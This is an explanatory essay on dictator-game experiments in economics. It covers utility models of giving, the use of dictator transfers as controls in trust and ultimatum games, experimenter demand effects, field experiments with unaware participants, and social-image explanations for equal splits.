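Here *a* is the weight the dictator puts on her own payoff, and *ρ* describes how willing she is to trade one person's payoff for the other's. When *ρ* is 1, she cares about the weighted sum of the payoffs, so she gives up her own money if the recipient gains enough from it. As *ρ* becomes more negative, she cares more about whoever has less. The estimates of *ρ* for the three approximate types were 0.62, −0.35 and 0.67.

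The students' average behaviour hid their different reactions to the price. On average, students passed 32% of their tokens when a token was worth three times as much to the recipient as to the dictator, and 20% when it was worth three times as much to the dictator. An efficient dictator passes far more tokens when they are worth more to the recipient, while an equalising dictator passes fewer because fewer are needed to make the payoffs equal.

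Andreoni and Miller also checked their estimates against other experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma where about 20% of people cooperated, the estimated preferences implied a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%. In public goods games, the estimates roughly matched what people contributed at the start, but people contributed less by the last round.

Andreoni and Miller's comparison with other dictator games left out two prominent double-blind experiments, in which even the experimenter could not find out what a given dictator had chosen. Average giving in those experiments was only 9% and 15%. Andreoni and Miller omitted them because the procedure seemed to change the situation too much, and they acknowledge that anonymity and framing may shift people's preferences. Their utility functions therefore describe how a person would respond to different prices under one particular procedure, and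 the same parameters cannot be assumed to hold under another.

In the last session, the experimenters also fixed the division of tokens and let 34 students choose how much every token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents, a choice the standard game doesn't offer. If a student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, a value of 10 cents gave them $1 and $13. A value of 6 cents gave them 60 cents and $7.80, so the student could give up 40 cents to reduce the other person's larger payoff by $5.20.

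Eight of the students lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind, as people with a large *α* would. But the students chose the full 10 cents 88% of the time, so most of them did not dislike a stranger's good luck enough to pay to reduce it.

### Why one transfer cannot identify a preference

The CES function shows why Andreoni and Miller needed several prices. Let *m* be the money the dictator would have if she gave nothing, and *p* the price of giving. Maximising her utility subject to *x* + *py* = *m* gives

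*x* / (*m* − *x*) = *A* × *p*^(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)), where *A* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)]^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

The left side is the money she keeps divided by the money she gives up. In the standard game, *p* is 1, so *ρ* has no separate effect and the ratio equals *A*. Anyone who keeps $7 and gives $3 has an *A* of 7/3, but many combinations of *a* and *ρ* produce that value.

Suppose Anna has a *ρ* of 0.5 and Ben has a *ρ* of −1, and both give $3 out of $10 in the standard game. The table shows what they give at other prices.

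| Each dollar given is worth | Anna gives | Anna's recipient gets | Ben gives | Ben's recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $5.63 | $16.88 | $1.98 | $5.95 |
| $1 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 33 cents | $1.25 | $0.42 | $4.26 | $1.42 |

When the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar given, Anna gives almost three times as much as Ben. She takes advantage of the low price of giving, while he wants the recipient to have a reasonable amount compared with himself, which now takes a smaller gift. When the recipient gets only a third of a dollar for each dollar given, Ben gives more than three times as much as Anna. So there is no general answer to which of them is more altruistic, though they look identical in the standard game, where the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given.

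Anna and Ben also put different weights on their own payoffs, with *a* at about 0.60 for Anna and about 0.84 for Ben. A researcher would have to assume a value of *ρ* before using the $3 to measure how much they care about themselves relative to the recipient.

### More decisions and a better treatment of zeros

Eight decisions per person are enough to test for consistency but too few to estimate each person's preferences precisely, and Andreoni and Miller grouped people who approximately fit a type and estimated preferences for each group. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, showed dictators the possible pairs of payoffs on a graph, which let them collect many more choices from each person and recover individual preferences. In an earlier version with the same title, Kariv and Markovits (2005) reported that standard demand theory described the choices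 very well. People again ranged from perfectly selfish to mainly concerned with the total payoff or with whoever had less.

Fisman and colleagues also used three-person budgets, in which the dictator divided money between herself and two others. These budgets separate how much she will give up for other people from how she would divide money among them, whereas a two-person game mixes the two. A dictator could be fairly selfish and still insist that the two recipients get equal amounts.

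The many zeros in dictator-game data create a further problem. A dictator with a CES utility function always gives at least a little, unless she is perfectly selfish, so researchers have to explain the zeros by some statistical adjustment outside the model. The Fehr–Schmidt function allows for zeros but not for gifts of $3. Moffatt and Zevallos (2021), in *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games*, wanted a function that allowed for both, and chose

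*U* = *a* ln(*x* − *b*) + (1 − *a*) ln(*y* + *b*)

They interpret *b* as the minimum payoff the dictator finds acceptable for herself. In a $10 game with *a* = 0.5, her ideal is to keep $5 plus *b*. If *b* is $2, she gives $3. If *b* is $5 or more, she gives nothing, and a dictator with a *b* of $8 would like to take $3 from the recipient but can't. The Kuhn–Tucker conditions in the title are mathematical rules for finding the best choice under limits like this. They let the researchers treat a gift of zero as evidence that *b* is at least a certain size, rather than as an exact measurement of *b*.

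They applied the model to 69 student dictators at the University of East Anglia, each of whom made nine decisions in which they could only give and nine in which they could only take. Twenty-two of them made the most selfish choice all 18 times. The dictators gave nothing in 88% of the giving decisions, but this doesn't show that they were unusually selfish, because in five of the nine giving decisions a dictator who gave nothing ended up with no more than the recipient. Someone who only disliked inequality would also have given nothing in those five.

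Moffatt and Zevallos estimated that *b* was £1.65 lower in the taking tasks, and suggested that dictators accepted less for themselves because they felt guilty about taking. The raw averages can't show this, because dictators ended up with more in the taking tasks, but those tasks also offered them more. The conclusion therefore depends on the model being right about how people respond to different budgets. If *b* does change with whether the dictator is giving or taking, then she cares about more than who ends up with what. Adding an option to take raises a similar problem for all of these models, because it can lead people who would otherwise give to keep everything.

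The share of selfish people also varies with the decisions they face. It was 23% among Andreoni and Miller's students, counting only those who never gave anything up, and 32% among Moffatt and Zevallos's. Both groups of researchers point out that some of these people might have given at other prices. Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a much larger body of evidence that a large majority of people have some kind of social preferences rather than being purely selfish.

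### Subtracting the dictator transfer

Economists still use the dictator game as a control for the ultimatum game. In one ultimatum experiment that Cooper and Kagel describe, average offers were 43 to 45% of the sum, depending on the stakes. Dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave 22 to 23%. The difference of about 20 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much the fear of rejection adds to offers, partly because the figures come from different experiments in different countries.

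For an individual, the difference between the ultimatum offer and the dictator gift measures how much the responder's veto changes the offer, which is not quite the same as fear of rejection. Suppose that two proposers are both convinced that the responder will reject any offer below $4. One would give nothing as a dictator and offers $4 in the ultimatum game, so her difference is $4. The other would give $5 in either game, which is already safe, so his difference is zero.

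The same method has been more influential in research on trust. In the investment game, or trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of her $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver can then return as much as he likes. In the original experiment, by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, senders passed $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back. Many researchers took the money sent as a measure of trust, and the money returned as a measure of reciprocity, or repaying kindness with kindness.

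Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, pointed out that a sender might pass money simply because she would like the receiver to have it, and that a receiver might return some for the same reason. He therefore compared three games, with different people in each:

- the original investment game
- a game in which the receiver cannot return anything, which makes the sender a dictator
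- a game in which the sender makes no decision, and the receiver gets an amount that matches what a sender passed in the original game

Cox measures trust as the money sent in the original game minus the money sent in the second. He measures reciprocity as the money returned in the original game minus the money returned in the third.

Cox's dictators had to face the same starting amounts and the same tripling as the senders, rather than play the standard game, because people respond to the price of giving. If we ignore the receiver's own $10 for simplicity, Anna would pass $5.63 in a game with tripling even if she expected nothing back. Someone who subtracted the $3 she gives in the standard game would wrongly attribute the remaining $2.63 to trust.

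*How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) found that senders passed less when the receiver could not repay them, and that receivers returned less when the sender had not chosen to send anything. Both differences were fairly small. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) attributes only a relatively small part of the money sent to senders expecting repayment.

The result for senders has held up better than the result for receivers. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) repeated the comparison with online workers and found trust but not reciprocity. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with an online sample in the United States. Senders again passed less when the receiver could not repay them, but receivers returned about as much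 when the money had arrived automatically as when a sender had chosen to pass it.

### When subtraction works

Subtraction can work even when dictator giving isn't altruism, but only if the other reasons for handing over money have the same effect in both games. Suppose that a sender passes $2 out of kindness and another $2 because she expects repayment, and that a wish to please the experimenter can add $1. The table shows what happens if that wish affects both games, only one, or neither.

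| The wish to please affects | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither game | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| both games | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| only the dictator game | $4 | $3 | $1 |
| only the trust game | $5 | $2 | $3 |

The correct figure for expected repayment is $2. If the wish to please affects both games equally, the dictator transfer overstates her kindness by half, but the difference between the two transfers is still $2. If it affects only the dictator game, the difference is $1, and if it affects only the trust game, the difference is $3.

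Researchers cannot assume that the effect is equal in both games. In the trust game, a participant has a selfish reason to pass money, because she may get more back. A dictator has no such reason, and may be more inclined to wonder why the experimenter has asked her to divide the money. If so, subtracting dictator-game giving from the amount passed in the trust game understates trust.

The calculation also assumes that the motives add together. A sender who dislikes the receiver might want to take $1 from him but expect enough repayment to justify sending $2 more than she otherwise would. She passes $1 in the trust game and nothing in the dictator game, so the difference between the games is $1, only half of the effect of expected repayment.

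Cox compared group averages, in which random variation in individual decisions largely cancels out. Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, instead scored each person. They had 297 people in Britain play both games online, and subtracted each person's dictator transfer from their trust-game transfer to measure how much they invested strategically in a partner. More patient people scored higher on average, but seven measures of patience, planning and risk-taking together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores.

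Most people gave the same amount in both games, so their scores were zero. This could mean that they expected no repayment, but the games also involved different kinds of partners. The dictator game used another real participant, while the trust game used a partner whose decisions the researchers had programmed in advance. Participants knew that some tasks were hypothetical, but not which ones. Keupp and colleagues cite evidence that people given such instructions behave as if every task were real. If some participants still doubted that the trust game partner would really respond, they had less reason to send money, and their scores would be too low. Others may have settled on an amount in one game and repeated it in the next.

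## Do people give because they think the experimenter wants it?

In the dictator game, a participant who wants to please the experimenter can simply give some money away. A researcher hands her $10 and asks how much she would like to pass to someone else. She may well conclude that the study is about sharing and that someone who shares nothing isn't really taking part. If she gives $3 for that reason, the gift has little to do with the recipient.

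Psychologists worried about this long before the first dictator game. In 1962, Martin Orne argued that participants try to work out what an experiment is for and adjust their behaviour to fit, often without realising it. He called the cues they rely on "demand characteristics". Jimenez-Buedo and Guala, in *Artificiality, Reactivity, and Demand Effects in Experimental Economics*, stress that many of these cues arise by accident from contact between participant and experimenter, so the experimenter may not control them.

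In 2010 the economist Daniel Zizzo defined experimenter demand effects as changes in behaviour "due to cues about what constitutes appropriate behavior". He thought the danger depended on how participants' beliefs about the study's purpose related to its real purpose. If the two are unrelated, the results are not systematically biased. If participants' beliefs push them away from the effect the experimenter is looking for, any effect that still appears is probably real, though perhaps underestimated. The results are harder to trust when those beliefs push participants toward the effect, as in the dictator game, where they can easily guess that the study is about giving.

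Jimenez-Buedo and Guala reply that a correct guess doesn't by itself determine how a participant behaves, because she also needs a motive for acting on it. She might treat the experiment as a puzzle with a right answer, want to be helpful, or worry about how the experimenter will judge her.

The objection has at least three versions, which call for different evidence. A dictator may give because the experimenter can see what she does. She may have guessed what result the experimenter expects and want to produce it. Or she may take the task itself as a request to give, even if nobody is watching and she doesn't know the hypothesis.

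Any of these is a bigger problem for measuring altruism than for comparing two versions of the game, because an effect that is the same size in both versions cancels out.

### Being watched by the experimenter

Hoffman and colleagues suggested several reasons why a dictator might care what the experimenter sees. She might think her choice affects whether he invites her to future experiments, or which ones. She might also not want to look greedy. They designed their double-blind procedure, published in 1994, to remove all these reasons.

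Each session had 14 recipients in one room and 15 people in another. One of the 15 served as the monitor for an extra $10 and handed each of the others a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes each contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two each contained 20 blank slips. One at a time, the participants took their envelopes to the back of the room and opened them inside a large cardboard box. Each person left ten pieces of paper in the envelope, in any mixture of bills and slips, and pocketed the rest, so all the returned envelopes felt the same.

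The participant sealed her envelope, dropped it into a box with the others and left. The monitor took the box to the recipients' room and recorded what was in each envelope, without any names. Because two envelopes had never contained money, a recipient who got ten blank slips could not be sure that someone had kept all the money.

Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, about two thirds gave nothing and only two gave half. Four gave $3 or more, including one who gave $9, one of the two amounts that the instructions used as examples. In the $10 game run by Forsythe and colleagues, where the experimenter could see who gave what, only 21% gave nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that dictators give mainly out of concern for what the experimenter or others might think or do.

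However, the two experiments differed in their instructions as well as in who could see the choice. The instructions of Forsythe and colleagues used the phrase "provisionally allocated", which suggests that the recipient already has some claim to the money. Hoffman and colleagues pointed this out, and their double-blind instructions don't contain the phrase. A dictator found the bills in her envelope and decided how many, "if any", to leave there.

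*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports that the economist George Loewenstein suggested demand could explain the double-blind results too. A participant who sees a researcher work so hard to hide her choice may infer that he expects her to keep the money. If so, the procedure replaced a hint to give with a hint to keep, and the low transfers are no closer to what she would do without any hints.

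Later evidence suggests that anonymity has a smaller effect. De Quidt and colleagues cite an experiment by Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder that found little effect. Engel's estimate across all the dictator games he collected is also much smaller than the drop Hoffman and colleagues found. It averages many procedures, some of which probably hid the dictator's choice less convincingly than a sealed envelope. But it includes far more than 36 dictators, and I think it is the better guide to how much a typical transfer depends on being watched.

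Some dictators also give when the experimenter has no way of knowing what they did. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) notes that people still shared in about 40% of cases in a later double-blind game by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith. Unless these dictators distrusted the procedure, they can't have given to impress the experimenter.

A double-blind procedure hides only how much each individual dictator gave. The dictator still knows she is in an experiment, that a researcher designed it, and that he will see the overall results. If she wants to help him get the result he hopes for, she can do that anonymously.

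### Guessing the hypothesis

Nobody can directly observe what a dictator would give if she had no thought of pleasing the experimenter. De Quidt and colleagues call this her natural action, and proposed a way to put limits on it. They told some dictators that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. Let *g*₊ be the average gift in the first group, *g*₋ the average gift in the second, and *n* the average natural gift. Then

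*g*₋ ≤ *n* ≤ *g*₊

if two assumptions hold. One is that people who respond to the experimenter's wishes go along with them rather than defy them. The other is that the explicit cues are stronger than any hints already present in the ordinary game.

They applied the method to 11 standard tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The "weak" cues stated what the researchers expected. The "strong" cues began "You will do us a favor if you", and went on to ask for more or less than the participant would normally give, work or invest. (The wording echoes a 1985 ultimatum experiment in which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton told participants that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings.)

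Responses to the weak cues averaged about 0.13 standard deviations and in most tasks were not significantly different from zero. Responses to the strong cues, in which the researchers asked for a favour, averaged 0.6 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues consider even the weak cues more informative than the hints in a typical experiment, and conclude that demand effects are usually small.

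The assumption that people comply with cues about what the experimenter wants has good support. In one test, 266 people made dictator decisions both with and without such cues. The *Online Appendix* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth classes 180 of them as compliers and only 7 as defiers.

The dictator game was one of the few tasks in which people clearly responded to weak cues about what the researchers expected. Dictators who read that the researchers expected them to give more gave 0.26 standard deviations more than dictators who read nothing about expectations. Those who read that the researchers expected them to give less gave about the same as dictators who read nothing about expectations.

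In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with the same materials. They recruited 751 American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and had each divide $1 with another user. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought the researchers expected people to send a large share or a small one.

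| What the dictator read | Thought the hypothesis was a large share | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers expect people to give more | 57% | 35 cents |
| Nothing about expectations | 14% | 32 cents |
| The researchers expect people to give less | 7% | 31 cents |

The cues clearly changed what people believed about the hypothesis, but neither had a significant effect on gifts. By de Quidt and colleagues' reasoning, the average gift in this game would have been between 31 and 35 cents if people weren't influenced by what they thought the experimenter wanted.

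The experiment contradicts the earlier one less than its title suggests. Gifts were 0.13 standard deviations larger when participants were cued to give more (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.31). The interval includes both zero and the earlier estimate of 0.26. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 cents out of a dollar.

Woodley and colleagues rule out effects larger than 0.2, but only by pooling the dictator game with two other experiments. One was about a moral dilemma and the other about whether briefly flashed photographs of politicians change political feelings. Participants in those experiments had no money to give away, so we can learn little about the dictator game from their answers.

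The average may also hide a larger effect on the people whose beliefs changed. The cue to give more caused a 43-percentage-point rise in the share of people who thought the researchers expected large gifts, and it raised the average gift by 3.4 cents. If the cue affected giving only by changing that belief, the people who changed their minds gave about 8 cents more, or as much as 18 cents more at the upper end of the confidence interval for the average effect. This calculation is rough because someone could accept that the researchers expected more than usual and still think they expected a small share.

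Dictators who saw no cue gave almost a third of the money on average, though only 14% of them thought that the researchers expected a large share. This is some evidence against the idea that people normally give to confirm a hypothesis about generosity. It doesn't rule the idea out, because participants had only two answers to choose from and answered after giving. Some who gave 30 cents may have counted that as a small share. Participants also reported what they thought the researchers had predicted, which may differ from what they thought the researchers wanted to see.

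These participants were all experienced at online studies, and a student who has just met the experimenter may be keener to help. Woodley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Coles, Wyatt and Frank, based mostly on students tested in person. It found a small but significant tendency to act in line with the stated hypothesis, and the effect was smaller online. But they also cite work by Winichakul and colleagues, who used the strong cues in tasks with lotteries and charitable donations and found small, inconsistent effects both in the laboratory and online. So guessing the hypothesis probably accounts for some of the giving in laboratories, but there is little evidence that it accounts for most of it.

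### Taking the task as a request

In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, the psychologist Rob Kurzban described a more basic worry. A dictator who gives nothing comes to a laboratory and reads instructions, then does almost nothing and collects the money. Giving is the only action the experimenter has made available to her, and Kurzban finds it easy to imagine that she feels an urge to give at least a little.

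A dictator can feel that urge without any view about the experimenter's hypothesis. She need not be trying to impress anyone, so hiding her choice in a sealed envelope would make no difference. Nicholas Bardsley studied games in which dictators could also take the recipient's money, and similarly concluded that giving may be an artefact of the experiment.

The small effects of explicit cues don't resolve this worry, because every group in those experiments faced the same request. Woodley and colleagues asked all their participants to divide a dollar with another person. Suppose that a typical participant would have shared 10 cents of a dollar she came across in ordinary life, and that being asked to divide it raises this to 32 cents. Telling her that the researchers expect more might add 3 cents, and telling her they expect less might take off 1 cent. The results would match those in the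 table, even though more than two thirds of her gift came from the request.

In this example, she would have shared 10 cents without the request, which is outside the bounds of 31 and 35 cents. The method fails because the hint built into the task is much stronger than the added cue to give less, which violates one of the method's assumptions. The cue doesn't withdraw the request, and she is still choosing how much to give.

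De Quidt and colleagues might not count this as a failure. They define the natural action for a given environment, which includes the setting and how the researcher describes the choice. If the description convinces a dictator that sharing is right, and she shares for that reason, her gift is natural in their sense. They say in a footnote that demand characteristics in Orne's sense also cover how people interpret a task, and that they concentrate on what participants infer about the experimenter's objective. So their bounds are useful for the question they ask, but a researcher who wants to know how much someone would share without being asked needs another kind of experiment.

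### A windfall at a bus stop

One way to remove the request is to give people money without telling them they are in a study. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer did this in Las Vegas, in an experiment published in 2013. The blog summary *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016) describes their method.

An actor waited at a bus stop. When someone else arrived, the actor stepped aside to take a phone call and turned his back. A second actor then hurried past, pretended to find $20 in casino chips in his pocket, and offered them to the person waiting, saying he was late for the airport. The chips made the story believable because they are of little use to someone leaving Las Vegas. The first actor returned after the second left, and the researchers waited 30 seconds before revealing the experiment.

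In another version, the man with the chips added that the person could split them with "that guy". Nobody shared in either version. Kurzban reports zero givers out of 60, so the true share of people who would give in this situation is unlikely to be much above 5%.

Winking and Mizer also approached people at similar bus stops and openly invited them to take part in a study with $20 in chips. Most of these people gave some away, much as dictators do in a laboratory. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, each participant privately divided the chips between envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE" while the researcher's back was turned, and added fake chips to make the envelopes feel alike. An assistant would later record the gift and hand it to a random person at a bus stop.

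Being watched is a poor explanation for why the people who knew about the study gave more, because the researcher could not see their choices. Kurzban concludes that, if one accepts the method, all giving in the dictator game comes from knowing that one is in an experiment. He adds that it would be hasty to make too much of one study of one population.

I think a more specific reason for caution is that giving was harder for people who didn't know about the study. Those who knew only had to drop chips into an envelope. Those who didn't had to walk up to a stranger, offer him gambling chips and explain where they came from, all within 30 seconds. In the comments on Decision Science News' *Kurzban*, Rory Sutherland pointed out that this would be embarrassing and might arouse suspicion. Guido Biele added that in the laboratory the recipient has also turned up for the experiment, whereas the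 man at the bus stop was just a passer-by. Telling people that they could split the chips dealt with part of Biele's objection, but it didn't make the conversation any less awkward.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed a fairer test. Both people at the bus stop would say they wanted the chips, and the man in a hurry would give all the chips to one of them. The other person would then have an equal claim. But as another contributor replied, the person with the chips would have to face someone who had just missed out, which adds a social pressure that an anonymous dictator doesn't feel.

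### Ten euros in the wrong letterbox

Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, also studied people who didn't know they were in an experiment, and found a very different result. He delivered transparent envelopes to 40 homes in the Dutch city of Tilburg, all addressed to one man who lived elsewhere. Anyone could see that they held two €5 notes and a card from Tilburg University thanking him for volunteering. To make this look like a real delivery mistake, Stoop first posted the envelopes to the man so they would have a postmark, then put them through the doors of houses with the same number as his in other streets.

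Twenty of the 40 envelopes reached the volunteer with money in them. Stoop compared this result with those of three groups of 40 people who knew they were taking part in a study. They got similar envelopes, with instructions to decide whether to send them on to the volunteer. Students who read the instructions in a laboratory sent on 23 envelopes with money. Local residents sent on 17 if they read the instructions in a laboratory and 16 if they read them at home.

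The closest comparison is between the two groups who decided at home. Those who knew about the study returned the money in 16 cases and those who didn't in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, and Stoop acknowledges that they could reveal only large effects. Still, these figures would be unlikely if knowing about the study raised the return rate by much more than about 12 percentage points. If people gave up money only because they knew they were in an experiment, hardly anyone in the unaware group would have returned it.

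However, the money in Stoop's envelopes already belonged to someone else. Anyone who kept it knew they were taking money meant for the volunteer, so returning it may show honesty more than generosity. Participants also had to post or deliver the envelope themselves, and they knew that nobody could trace their choice. Stoop suggests that ownership and effort may have mattered more than scrutiny, and that the double-blind procedure may already have removed much of scrutiny's effect.

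The name and address on the envelope also made it obvious what a decent person would do, whether or not there was an experiment. At the bus stop, nothing suggested that the stranger had any right to the chips. Jimenez-Buedo and Guala point out that people interpret familiar situations as well as strange ones, so moving an experiment out of the laboratory changes the cues without removing them. A test closer to the standard game would give people a windfall of their own and an easy, private way to share it, without letting them know they were being studied. Neither Winking and Mizer nor Stoop met all of these conditions.

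## Do people give in order to look fair, to others or to themselves?

A dictator might care what the recipient thinks of her, and what she thinks of herself, as well as what the experimenter thinks. In most dictator games, even double-blind ones, the recipient knows that someone in the other room had $10 and decided how much to pass on. A recipient who gets $1 may think badly of that person without knowing who it was. The dictator also knows what she did, and may not want to think of herself as greedy. Concern for either her social image or her self-image could lead her to give $5 without caring how the recipient fares.

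### Why wanting to look fair leads to equal splits

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) set out to explain several patterns together. Many dictators give exactly half, while gifts just below half or anywhere above it are often rare. People also share more when others can see what they do. A smoothly curved dislike of inequality can't produce exact equal splits, and it doesn't explain why dictators would care who is watching.

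Take the sum of money as 1 and the transfer as *t*. In their model, the dictator's utility is

*U* = *F*(1 − *t*, *m*) + *θ* × *G*(*t* − ½)

*F* increases with the money she keeps, 1 − *t*, and with her image, *m*. *G* is highest when *t* is one half and falls as *t* moves away from one half in either direction. *θ* is how much she cares about fairness, which only she knows. Her image, *m*, is what the audience believes *θ* to be after seeing the gift. The audience is the recipient and anyone else who learns the outcome, possibly including the experimenter.

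A larger gift can improve a dictator's image because fair-minded people are more willing to give. Any dictator who gives another dollar loses a dollar, but one with a higher *θ* gets more satisfaction from narrowing the gap. The audience can therefore reasonably take a larger gift as a sign of a higher *θ*, so dictators give more than they otherwise would to set themselves apart from less fair-minded people.

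Giving more than half doesn't make a dictator look fairer. Giving $6 out of $10 makes the split unequal again, which bothers fair-minded people most. The most fair-minded dictators would all like to look fairer than people who are slightly less fair-minded, but giving more than $5 wouldn't help, so they all give $5.

The model also explains why few people give slightly less than half. A dictator who gives $4.90 instead of $5 saves 10 cents, but the audience takes her for someone less fair-minded than anyone who splits equally. If that bothers her more than losing 10 cents, she gives the full $5.

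Andreoni and Bernheim point out that if dictators wanted to look altruistic, the equal split would have no special status, and people who cared a great deal about their image might give more than half. So if image explains the cluster of gifts at one half, dictators want to look fair, and fairness isn't the same as concern for the recipient's welfare.

The model fits the two ends of the distribution less well. In the model, nobody gives more than half, but about one in twenty dictators in Engel's collection gave everything. The model needs a further assumption to explain the largest group, those who give nothing. For example, some people may not care about fairness at all, or may not care what others think.

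### Blaming a small gift on chance

To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim gave dictators an excuse for giving little. They recruited students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had the dictator in each pair split $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient got. But some of the dictators' choices were randomly replaced with a split that gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal probability. Nobody but the dictator could tell whether one of these amounts was random or chosen.

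A recipient who gets $1 may have a stingy dictator or may just be unlucky. Bad luck becomes more believable as chance intervenes more often, so the model predicts that more dictators will give exactly $1 and fewer will split equally. Each of the 29 dictators made decisions at four probabilities of intervention, from zero to 75%. The table shows their choices at zero and 75%.

| Amount given out of $20 | Chance never intervenes | Chance intervenes 75% of the time |
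|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

At the highest probability, recipients would get $1 by chance in 37.5% of pairs and by the dictator's choice in another 12%. About three quarters of the recipients with $1 would therefore have received it by chance, so a recipient could infer little about their partner from the amount.

Another 30 dictators played a version in which chance gave the recipient $0 or $20. When chance never intervened, 57% split equally and 30% gave nothing. As chance became more likely to intervene, equal splits again became rarer, but this time dictators gave $0 instead. None chose $1 at any probability, so a gift of $1 was attractive only when recipients could attribute it to chance. Across the two versions, the shifts were statistically significant up to a probability of 50%, but not beyond it.

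A dictator who cared only about money would have kept all $20 in either version, but in the first version many gave up a dollar to have the excuse. The excuse could work only on other people, because each dictator knew when she chose that chance had left the decision to her. This is good evidence that social image, as distinct from self-image, influenced giving.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in an ordinary dictator game, because Andreoni and Bernheim deliberately made the audience prominent. They cite a typical figure of 20 to 30% for equal splits in the laboratory, about half or less of the share they observed when chance never intervened. We also can't assume that the 34% who still split equally when chance was most likely to intervene were sincerely fair. Chance never produced an equal split, so anyone who gave $10 was visibly responsible for it and could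 expect full credit.

### Paying to leave before the recipient finds out

If people give to avoid looking selfish, some of them should prefer to avoid situations where they could give. Psychologists had seen signs of this outside the dictator game. In a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner, a caller whose accent suggested that he was African American phoned white liberals and conservatives, pretending to have dialed the wrong number. He said he had used his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

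*What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) describes Gaertner's experiment and builds a similar way out into an anonymous dictator game. Students at Carnegie Mellon University first divided $10 with someone in the same room who did not yet know about the game. The instructions told the dictator that the recipient would read about it afterwards, even if the gift was zero. The experimenters then made the dictator a surprise offer to take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear of the game.

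No one who cares only about the final amounts should choose to leave. A selfish dictator can keep $10 by staying, and one who cares about the recipient can stay, keep $9 and give $1. The only advantage of leaving is that the recipient doesn't find out about the game.

In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators took the $9, and in a repeat 9 of 21 did. Dana and colleagues then tried a private version in which the recipient would never find out about the game either way. Any gift came with a note thanking the recipient for their time and mentioning an additional payment, as if it were part of the pay for an earlier task.

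| | Standard game (both studies) | Private game |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 61 | 24 |
| Planned to give something | 70% | 54% |
| Average planned gift | $2.49 | $1.79 |
| Took $9 and left | 33% | 4% |

The private game helps to rule out other explanations for leaving. Dictators might have taken the $9 because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, or because they preferred to avoid making a choice. Both reasons apply equally in the private game, but only one person left it. Self-image can't easily explain the difference either, since a dictator who leaves knows what she has done in both games, and leaving mainly changes what the recipient knows.

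Dana and colleagues suggest that caring about appearances is useful so often that people do it automatically, which could explain why someone would pay a dollar to protect their reputation with a person who doesn't know who they are. Their example comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train, although they will never see the passengers again.

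In the two rounds of the standard game, dictators planned to give away $152 in total. After some of them left the game, the recipients got about $94. So more than a third of the money depended on the recipient knowing about the game, or at least on the dictator having no cheap way to keep the recipient from knowing.

Dana and colleagues propose a simple utility function for dictators who want to do what the recipient expects. Let *e* be the amount the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and *a* how much it bothers her to give a different amount. With $10 to divide,

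*U* = (10 − *t*) − *a* × |*e* − *t*|

Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. If *a* is 2, she gives $5 and has a utility of 5. If *a* is 0.5, she gives nothing and has a utility of 7.5. In both cases she would rather leave, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing, so leaving gives her a utility of 9. This explains why 3 of the 18 dictators who planned to give nothing also left.

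Under this model, everyone who gives would prefer to leave, but 26 of the 43 dictators who planned to give stayed and gave. They must have had another reason to give, and Dana and colleagues accept that some people genuinely care about others' welfare.

Some dictators may have left to spare the recipient's feelings, since a recipient who learns that a stranger kept most of $10 may feel slighted. However, 17 of the dictators who left had just decided to give the recipient some money, and then gave nothing. If they cared mainly about the recipient's feelings, they could have given a little more instead.

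Concern for appearances can also make people less generous. In interviews afterwards, some participants said that a dictator ought to keep all $10 and that others expected this. A dictator who believes this might want to share but keep everything to avoid looking foolish, in which case giving nothing would understate her concern for the recipient.

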